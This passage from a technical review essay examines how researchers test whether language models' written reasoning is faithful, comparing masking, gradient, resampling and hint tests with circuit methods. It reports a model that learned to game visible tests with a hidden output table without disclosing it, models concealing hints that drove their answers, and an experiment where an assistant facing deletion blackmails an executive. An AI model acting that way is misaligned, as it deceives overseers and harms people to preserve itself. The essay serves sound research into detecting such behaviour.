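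In the case shown in the last row, high sufficiency does suggest that the model isn't using the reasoning. But the rigidity study's single-sentence prompt still includes the question, so a capable model can often answer correctly whatever sentence comes with it. Sufficiency alone therefore cannot distinguish this case from the two above it in that study's test. It would help to ask the question with no reasoning and subtract that result. Zhao and colleagues do something similar when they subtract the probability of the answer with the step altered, so their treatment of sufficiency is the better guide to whether a model uses a step.

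### Three criteria as information flow

Both scores apply to individual steps, whereas Jia and colleagues consider the reasoning as a whole and keep the criteria separate. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they define:

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low
- completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero
- necessity: A depends causally on C

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a reader of the reasoning assigns equal probability to four options, the entropy is 2 bits. If it assigns 97 per cent to one option and 1 per cent to each of the others, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Jia and colleagues use a separate language model as the reader, to test whether the text would be informative to an outsider. A low value means that the reader strongly favours one answer, but that answer may differ from the one the original model gave.

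I(P; A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that the prompt removes once the reasoning is known:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

Suppose a reader has 1.5 bits of uncertainty after reading the reasoning and 0.2 bits after also reading the prompt. The prompt adds 1.3 bits of information that the reasoning lacked, so the reasoning does not screen off the prompt.

The three properties are not quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues describe them that way. Full sufficiency implies completeness, but neither implies necessity. Entropy cannot be negative, so I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), and reasoning that fully determines the answer is therefore also complete. This means a text that ends by stating its answer can satisfy sufficiency and completeness without mentioning the hint that produced the answer. Whether that amounts to disclosure is a separate question.

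### Masks and gradients

To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues first interfere with the model's attention. One mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, and another stops them from attending to the reasoning. The researchers then compare the model's answer probabilities p with and without each mask, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

- masking measure of completeness = D(p(A | P, C), p(A | C)), where lower is better
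- masking measure of necessity = D(p(A | P, C), p(A | P)), where higher is better

The first mask blocks only the direct link from prompt to answer. The model has already used the prompt to compute its vectors for the reasoning tokens, and these vectors may carry information about a hint that the text never mentions. A low value for the first measure therefore indicates that the information passed through the reasoning tokens, but a human reader might not find it in the text.

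The alternative is to measure how sensitive the answer is to each token. For token t, let g(t) be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the token's embedding. A large value means that a slight change to the embedding would noticeably change how well the model predicts the answer. The gradient measures are shares of the total:

- direct prompt dependence = sum of g(t) over the prompt / sum over all tokens
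- dependence on reasoning = sum of g(t) over the reasoning / sum over all tokens

If the sums are 30 for the prompt, 60 for the reasoning and 10 for the answer tokens, the prompt's share is 0.30 and the reasoning's share is 0.60. Jia and colleagues use the prompt's share to measure completeness, where lower is better, and the reasoning's share to measure necessity, where higher is better. But both are shares of the same total, so when one rises the other usually falls, and together they provide much less evidence than two independent measures would. The sums also favour long reasoning, because each extra token adds to its share. Gradients can miss dormant backups in written reasoning, as they can in circuits.

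### Checking the measures against reported hints

Jia and colleagues checked these measures against a hint test on GPQA, with four language models as judges. Qwen3-8B's texts acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases, compared with 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored better on the entropy measure and both gradient measures. It scored worse on the masking measure of necessity, because hiding the reasoning changed its answers less.

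They conclude that this masking measure is unreliable, but it may have been right. A hint test does not check whether a model needs its reasoning, so it cannot show which measure of necessity is correct.

The study also compared only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had an even chance of putting them in the expected order. The significance tests show that the models differ on each measure, which does not validate the measures.

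Jia and colleagues' better argument against the masking measures is that they become unstable when a model is nearly certain of its answer. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of almost 1 with nothing hidden. If a mask reduces this to 0.01, the divergence is about 4.6. If the mask reduces it to 0.0001, the divergence doubles to about 9.2, though the answer has become very unlikely in both cases. In a model trained to repair code, the masking measure of completeness varied strongly and irregularly with the model's certainty, while the gradient measure changed more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients, but they still recommend masking with a separate open model when only the developer has access to the original model's weights.

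### Training models to use their reasoning

The same view of information flow suggests a way to train models. In the reinforcement learning that Jia and colleagues use, a model writes several responses to each prompt, receives a reward for each, and updates its weights to favour the better ones. They leave the responses and rewards alone and change only the update, in one of four ways:

- Update mask: answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt while the model computes the update.
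- Gradient mask: attention works normally, but the model does not learn from the direct link between prompt and answer.
- CoT Gradient: only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT: a disturbance to the model's representation of the prompt makes direct reliance on it less useful.

The first experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. All four changes made the model mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. However, any text containing the same number counted as mentioning the guess, even if the model presented that number as its own result.

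A second test in the same experiment avoids this problem. The researchers changed the guessed number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how much the answer probabilities moved. During ordinary training, changes to the prompt increasingly outweighed changes to the reasoning. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the reasoning had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more. FACT helped less consistently.

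They next trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing visible tests. With every method, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never revealed the table and instead contained generic remarks about debugging. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the reasoning reveal the table much more often, but the gradient mask did not. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

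The last experiment is the most informative about hint reporting, because the training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only when they tested it. CoT Gradient did not reduce the model's accuracy on problems without hints, and it did not make the model less likely to follow a wrong hint. But ordinary training made the model steadily less likely to acknowledge in its reasoning when it had followed a hint, while its explicit acknowledgements remained stable with CoT Gradient.

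## Which criterion each test checks, and where the comparison fails

The table includes nearly all the tests covered so far. A pass is a result that supports the explanation, which means the behaviour changes in a necessity test and survives or returns in a sufficiency test. The last two columns list the doubts that remain after each result.

| Test | Altered | Held fixed | Criterion | Open after a pass | Open after a fail |
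|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component | its output, in a clean run | prompt, earlier components | necessity | damage from an unnatural value | redundancy, self-repair |
| Noising a component | its output, using a corrupted run's value | clean prompt, earlier components | necessity | what else the behaviour needs | redundancy, features common to both prompts |
| Denoising a component | its output, using a clean run's value | corrupted prompt, earlier components | sufficiency | how the component got its value | whether it works with others |
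| Path patching | one connection | other connections | either, by direction | the rest of the route | redundancy, missing partners |
| Ablation after removing known parts | a further component | prompt | necessity given that loss | role in the intact model | backups for other parts |
| Running a circuit alone | everything outside it | prompt, circuit | sufficiency | a second mechanism | a missing part or a harsh replacement value |
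| Removing a circuit | the whole circuit | prompt, rest of the model | necessity | parts left out | a backup outside the circuit |
| Damaging circuit and model together | the same subset in both | the rest of each | circuit completeness | subsets nobody tried | which part is missing |
| Minimality | one part, after a chosen subset | rest of the circuit | necessity of each part | importance in the intact model | subsets nobody tried |
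| Early answering | text after a cut | prompt, earlier text | necessity of the missing text | whether the text is accurate | the same steps inside the network |
| Inserted mistake | one sentence, then a new continuation | prompt, earlier text | necessity | harm from false information | neglect or silent repair |
| Inserted argument, with repair assessed | a passage, then a new continuation | prompt | necessity and consistency | unmentioned influences | a passage the model overlooked |
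| Filler of equal length | the whole text | prompt, length | necessity of content for accuracy | which content matters | extra computation or an easy question |
| A single "..." | the whole text | prompt | necessity | unmentioned influences | a direct route from the prompt |
| Paraphrase | wording | prompt, meaning | whether exact wording is unnecessary | hidden information in the new ending | meaning lost in rewording |
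| Unlearning a step | weights | prompt, with no reasoning | necessity of the step's knowledge | whether the model uses the text | failed unlearning or another route |
| Hint test | prompt | nothing in the reasoning | reporting completeness for one cue | other influences | whether the text affected the answer |
| Sampling until a hint appears | the sample | hinted prompt | reporting completeness in one of k attempts | the typical attempt | rarer mentions |
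| Swapping in hinted reasoning | reasoning | prompt without the hint | sufficiency | copying of a stated answer | reasoning that needs the hint beside it |
| Shuffling steps | order | prompt, content | necessity of the order | accuracy of the steps | steps that work in any order |
| True-Thinking Score | one step, with earlier steps intact or altered | question | necessity and sufficiency, averaged | which of them produced the score | effects through later steps |
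| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | one step, then a new continuation | prompt, earlier steps | necessity for a correct answer | how the model reached its own answer | another sound solution |
| One sentence removed or shown alone | that sentence or all the others | question | necessity, with sufficiency counted against | unreadable replies | parallel reasons |
| Hiding the prompt from the answer | attention to the prompt | reasoning and its vectors | screening off | information in vectors but not in words | distortion when the model is certain |
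| Hiding the reasoning from the answer | attention to the reasoning | prompt | necessity | accuracy of the text | a direct route from the prompt |
| Gradient shares | nothing | everything | local necessity and screening off | effects of larger changes | dormant backups, differences in length |
| Outside reader's uncertainty | the model that reads | reasoning | sufficiency | whether the original model used the text | the reader's ability |

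### Tests that match

The closest match is between noising a circuit component and inserting a mistake into written reasoning. Both corrupt one part, and the change affects what comes after it, which is later layers in the model and later sentences in the text.

Running a circuit alone corresponds to answering from the reasoning without the prompt, since both measure Y(S, ∅). But the circuit test disables most of the network, while the reasoning test removes the prompt and leaves the network intact. A capable model may solve a problem from a partial solution, in which case the text is sufficient only for models that can complete it. Jia and colleagues come close to the reasoning test by hiding the prompt from the answer tokens and, separately, by giving the text to another model.

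Removing a whole circuit corresponds to replacing a chain of thought with "...", and denoising corresponds to moving reasoning from a hinted run into an unhinted one. Minimality resembles pruning unnecessary steps, except that a backup head can stay in a minimal circuit because it matters once other heads are removed, whereas pruning would probably delete a redundant check.

Circuit components have no wording, so circuits have no counterpart to paraphrasing the reasoning or to the hint test's check on what the text mentions. The completeness test for the Mary and John circuit damages the circuit and the model in the same way and then compares them. None of the reasoning tests does this. The comparison works because a circuit, unlike a text, is a smaller version of the model.

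### Reasoning can be a cause and still be false

A chain of thought is part of the model's input when it answers, so it can cause the answer. It also contains statements about why the answer is right, and these can be false. An attention head can cause an answer too, but it contains no statements, so only researchers' descriptions of it can be false.

Barez and colleagues recount a case where the difference matters. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with a cosine of 0.8 and a final answer of 4. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to which others. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because it led to 4.

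This text might still pass a necessity test. If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6 and the model then answered 3, the written value would be necessary for the answer. But the text presents 4 as following from 0.8, when the model had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8. Interventions on the text would not reveal this, because they start after the model has written the number.

### Keeping or rewriting the later text

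A researcher who alters a sentence also has to decide what to do with the sentences after it. Suppose she deletes the multiplication from the Huhulian chain. If she keeps the later sentence that gives the result as 7.2 per cent, the model can still reach the same answer by copying that figure. If she lets the model rewrite everything after the deletion, it may well reach the same answer by doing the multiplication again.

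Circuit researchers also choose whether to let later layers respond to a change. McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's direct contribution with the later layers held fixed, and its total effect with those layers free to respond. With text, the model samples its continuation, so a researcher needs many continuations to estimate the effect of a change.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared two ways of measuring a sentence's importance. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and ten problems from the MATH dataset that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, for a total of 20 reasoning chains averaging 144 sentences.

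- Forced answers: they stopped the model before and after the sentence, made it answer 100 times at each point, and compared the answers.
- Resampling: they let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from the point just before it, and compared the final answers.

When the model continues from just before the sentence, it may write nearly the same sentence again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, as judged by a similarity score below the median. The importance of a sentence is then

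importance = D(answers with a different sentence, answers with the original sentence)

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Sentences containing calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait", had larger effects than calculations with resampling.

For example, one of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Suppose the model next writes that it will check the result by converting the number to decimal. If forced to answer at that point, the model would still give 20, so the sentence would seem unimportant. But if it continues, it may carry out the check and get 19.

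Once the model has made that plan, it may nearly always do the conversion. In that case the conversion has a low resampling score, even though the model needs it to reach 19. Resampling can therefore miss a calculation, and forced answers can miss the sentence that led the model to do it.

Resampling also requires a model that sometimes writes something different. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model was inconsistent, and they left out sentences that came after its answer had settled. Their rankings may not hold for easy questions, where most of the dispute about unnecessary reasoning arises. The method also takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a single chain of 144 sentences requires 14,400.

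### Text the model would not write

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of an inserted sentence matters. They call an edit "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written the sentence at that point, and "off-policy" otherwise.

Their main scenario is a fictional company that plans to wipe an AI assistant at 5 pm. The assistant learns from emails that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair, and in many runs it blackmails the executive. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

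They first looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shifts | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

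The model ignored resampled sentences much less often than off-policy ones, but in the blackmail scenario resampled sentences shifted its plan only slightly more often. The effects on final outcomes differed more. Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect, whereas resampled ones reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100 per cent.

If this applies more widely, tests that insert text will often underestimate how much a model depends on its reasoning. Barez and colleagues warned of the opposite error, in which the answer changes because the edited text is strange. Both errors can happen, so an odd edit makes the result harder to interpret whether or not the answer changes. The comparison between resampled and handwritten sentences is imperfect, because a resampled sentence may refer to details of the case that a general handwritten one lacks, which could account for part of its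 greater effect.

Inserting a sentence from another context resembles resample ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on another prompt. On-policy resampling has no counterpart in circuits, because a model can continue the same text in many ways but a component computes only one value for a given input. A researcher who wants a different value has to get it from somewhere else.

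Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express it again later, much as backup heads take over when name movers are removed. Macar and colleagues resampled each time the idea returned and counted the interventions needed to keep it out. They call this count the sentence's resilience. They then compared the outcomes of runs without the idea to those of runs with the original sentence.

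They did this for four reasoning models, with 20 chains per model that ended in blackmail and 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and outcomes with and without them diverged by only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half the runs ended in blackmail, that would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

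The result for plans follows partly from the method, since runs that never contain anything like a plan to threaten the executive are unlikely to end in a threat. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could blackmail someone without writing about its own survival. Macar and colleagues describe the self-preservation result as a null finding and accept that the motive might operate inside the network without appearing in the text.

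### "So the answer is B"

Suppose a prompt includes a professor's hint that the answer is B. The model writes an argument for B that never mentions the professor and ends with "so the answer is B". After writing this, it will almost certainly answer B, even if the hint is removed from the prompt. The text therefore screens off the prompt even though it omits the hint that caused the answer.

Some invented figures show how much the last sentence contributes. Assume that the prompt contains the hint half the time, and treat all the other options as one:

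| Text the model has read | Chance of B with hint | Chance of B without hint | Information the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 bits |
| Argument and "so the answer is B" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 bits |

In the first row, a reader who does not know whether the prompt contained the hint gives B a probability of 0.70, which is an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. For a reader who does know, the average uncertainty is 0.73 bits. Jia and colleagues write the difference, 0.15 bits, as I(P; A | C). The last sentence reduces this difference to zero without giving the reader any information about the professor.

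Conversely, a model might write "the professor suggests B, but I should consider every option" and then stop. This text reports the hint, but the prompt still affects which answer the model gives.

Jia and colleagues call an unmentioned hint a "paradigmatic" failure of completeness. This is true of their own illustration, where the reasoning stays almost the same while the answer changes, so the text does not determine the answer. But a text that omits the hint can still be complete by their definition if the model argues for the hinted option and states it, as DeepSeek-14B might do for the trade routes.

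Macar and colleagues give a real example of how little a closing sentence may contribute. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" went with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, so it is nearly sufficient for the answer. But resampling showed that the sentence itself had a tiny causal effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

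Written reasoning can pass a sufficiency test just because it states the answer. Similarly, restoring a network's whole residual stream after the last layer brings back any answer. With text, researchers can reduce this problem by deleting the stated answer before they measure sufficiency or screening off.

### Four requirements for faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

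- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If reversing a statement leaves the answer unchanged, the statement is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on some other motive.
- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause of the conclusion.
- Soundness: the steps meet the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues use four criteria: soundness, relevance, dependence and completeness. Relevance corresponds to the necessity of a single step, dependence roughly to the necessity of the whole text, and completeness to reporting completeness. None of the four corresponds to sufficiency. Barez and colleagues call the criteria jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a text can accurately describe a model's bad reasoning.

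The relevance requirement has the usual difficulty with redundancy. In one of their examples, a model writes "144 = 12 × 12" and concludes that the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the equation does not change the answer, so the equation counts as irrelevant, even though the model may have retrieved that same fact from its weights.

They then sort the known failures by the requirements they violate:

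| Failure | Requirements violated | Their verdict on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a hint or bias | dependence, relevance, completeness | actively misleading |
| Correcting an error silently | relevance, completeness, soundness | partly useful |
| Using a hidden shortcut | completeness | incomplete but not false |

The hint test can show only a failure of completeness, because it never alters the text. The first row nevertheless lists the test's usual result as three failures.

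Other tests do alter the text, and their results vary. More than 20 per cent of the texts that Zaman and Srivastava had flagged for omitting a hint passed the filler test in many settings, reaching 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint. The answer did depend on the reasoning in those cases, so they belong in the last row of the table, with the incomplete texts. The texts that failed may belong in the first row, or the model may have had two ways of reaching the answer.

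Macar and colleagues tested dependence more gradually. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model MMLU questions, each 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, placed each opening after a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

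The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted opening got longer. The increase was usually gradual, so it cannot come only from copying an answer stated at the end. Such copying was a possible explanation for the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured. Macar and colleagues call this gradual effect "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices. Consistent with this, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in the hinted runs.

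The experiment is less conclusive about where the bias came from. The researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any chain that ends in a particular answer is likely to push another run towards that answer, even if the chain was written without a hint. Comparing these chains with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint contributed.

Their study of job applications also suggests that an unmentioned influence can act through the text. Models almost never mention race or gender in their reasoning about such applications. When the same CV was given a Black woman's name or a white man's name, an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions was associated with differences in the kinds of sentence the model wrote. The average covers eight CVs, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. The figure comes from a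 regression, so it is weaker causal evidence than the transplants.

It seems better to record the omission of a decisive hint only as a failure of completeness, and to leave the other two requirements open until someone tests them by altering the text. Barez and colleagues could reply that dependence means dependence on the real cause, which was the hint. But then every text that omits a decisive hint fails the dependence requirement by definition, so the requirement adds nothing to completeness and the table counts one omission twice.

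### Testing written reasoning from inside the model

The attribution graph for the trigonometry problem explains a single answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies internal tests to whole benchmarks, to check whether the features active after a model has reasoned in writing also support the answer it gives without reasoning.

They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They treat each feature as a concept. The test has four steps:

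1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record the features active at the answer position.
2. The model answers again after writing out its reasoning, and they record the features at the same position.
3. They identify the features active in both runs.
4. They remove these shared features from the direct run and measure the drop in the probability of the answer.

They include only questions on which both runs give the same answer. Removing the shared features tests necessity. To test sufficiency, they overwrite the whole activation with zeros, put back only the shared features, and calculate the share of the lost probability that returns:

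recovery = (probability with shared features − probability with zeros) / (original probability − probability with zeros)

For comparison, they repeat both tests with randomly chosen features. The table gives some of their results for two models. The drops are averages over the layers:

| Model and benchmark | Drop, shared features | Drop, random unshared features | Recovery, shared features | Recovery, random features |
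|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LogiQA | 0.64 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.92 | 0.18 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

Qianli Wang and colleagues conclude that the shared features are both necessary and sufficient. The evidence is strong for Qwen3-8B but weak for Llama-3.1-8B, where random features recovered 92 per cent of the lost probability. On LogiQA, an average of 13 of Llama's 18 active features were shared, so a random selection of 13 would contain most of them. Removing the unshared features, of which there were only about four, did nearly half as much damage as removing the 13 shared ones.

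They also removed extra unshared features along with the shared ones, found little further damage, and called the shared set complete. This test is close to circuit completeness, applied to the features of one layer. It does not measure reporting completeness, and they found influential features that the written reasoning never mentioned.

The test also has a version of the "so the answer is B" problem. Both runs are about to give the same answer, so some shared features may represent that answer rather than the reasons for it. The researchers excluded features that respond to a lone letter such as "B", and 99.7 per cent of the effect remained. But a model may represent "B is the right option" differently from the letter alone. In one of their examples, about Chinese folk art, the reasoning contains "So, the answer is B" twice.

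Like the unlearning test, the main version removes something from a run that contains no written reasoning. A large drop therefore shows that the direct answer relies on features that are also active after reasoning, but not that the text caused the answer. The researchers also removed the shared features from the run with reasoning and found similarly large drops, but those features may come from either the question or the text.

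They contrast their approach with that of Xi Chen and colleagues (2026), who copy features from a run with reasoning into a run without it and measure how much the answer gains. That is denoising, so it tests sufficiency.

They describe *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), by Donald Ye and colleagues, as a different kind of test. Despite the word "Mechanistic" in its title, they group its measure with those that alter the input or the reasoning and check the answer. The measure works step by step, so longer chains take more computation. By that description, it is closer to the truncation and inserted-error tests than to activation patching.

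### How far the measures agree

If these measures all captured one property, they should rank the same chains in roughly the same order. Qianli Wang and colleagues compared their measure with several others, using Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA. Its rank correlation was about 0.10 with the tests of Lanham and colleagues and 0.25 with the unlearning test (1 means identical rankings).

A third correlation, of 0.30, is with a score that measures the mismatch between the model's written reasoning and a map of its internal computation. A higher score means less faithful reasoning, so unless the researchers reversed its sign, the positive correlation means that the two measures tend to conflict.

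They take low correlations as a sign that their measure adds something new. That may be true, but a measure that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with the other measures. They acknowledge that there is no known correct answer to check against, and they ran this comparison on only one model and one benchmark.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing such measures, and it has changed how researchers run the tests. In a later study, Zaman and Srivastava replace a chain of reasoning with a single "...", citing the benchmark as evidence that filler tokens give more reliable results when they do not repeat. Qianli Wang and colleagues adopted the benchmark's graded scoring, which records how much the probability of an answer changes instead of only whether the answer changes.

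Under that scoring, early answering and filler tokens gave almost identical averages for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.647 and 0.648. This is unsurprising because both tests remove nearly all the reasoning and keep the prompt. Inserted mistakes averaged 0.40 and paraphrasing −0.04. The low figure for paraphrasing counts in favour of the reasoning, so averaging the four scores would make little sense.

Measures can also agree only weakly even when the same study applies them to the same sentences. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed, with the later text held fixed. These effects correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, as one would expect if blocking attention captures direct effects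 and resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between.
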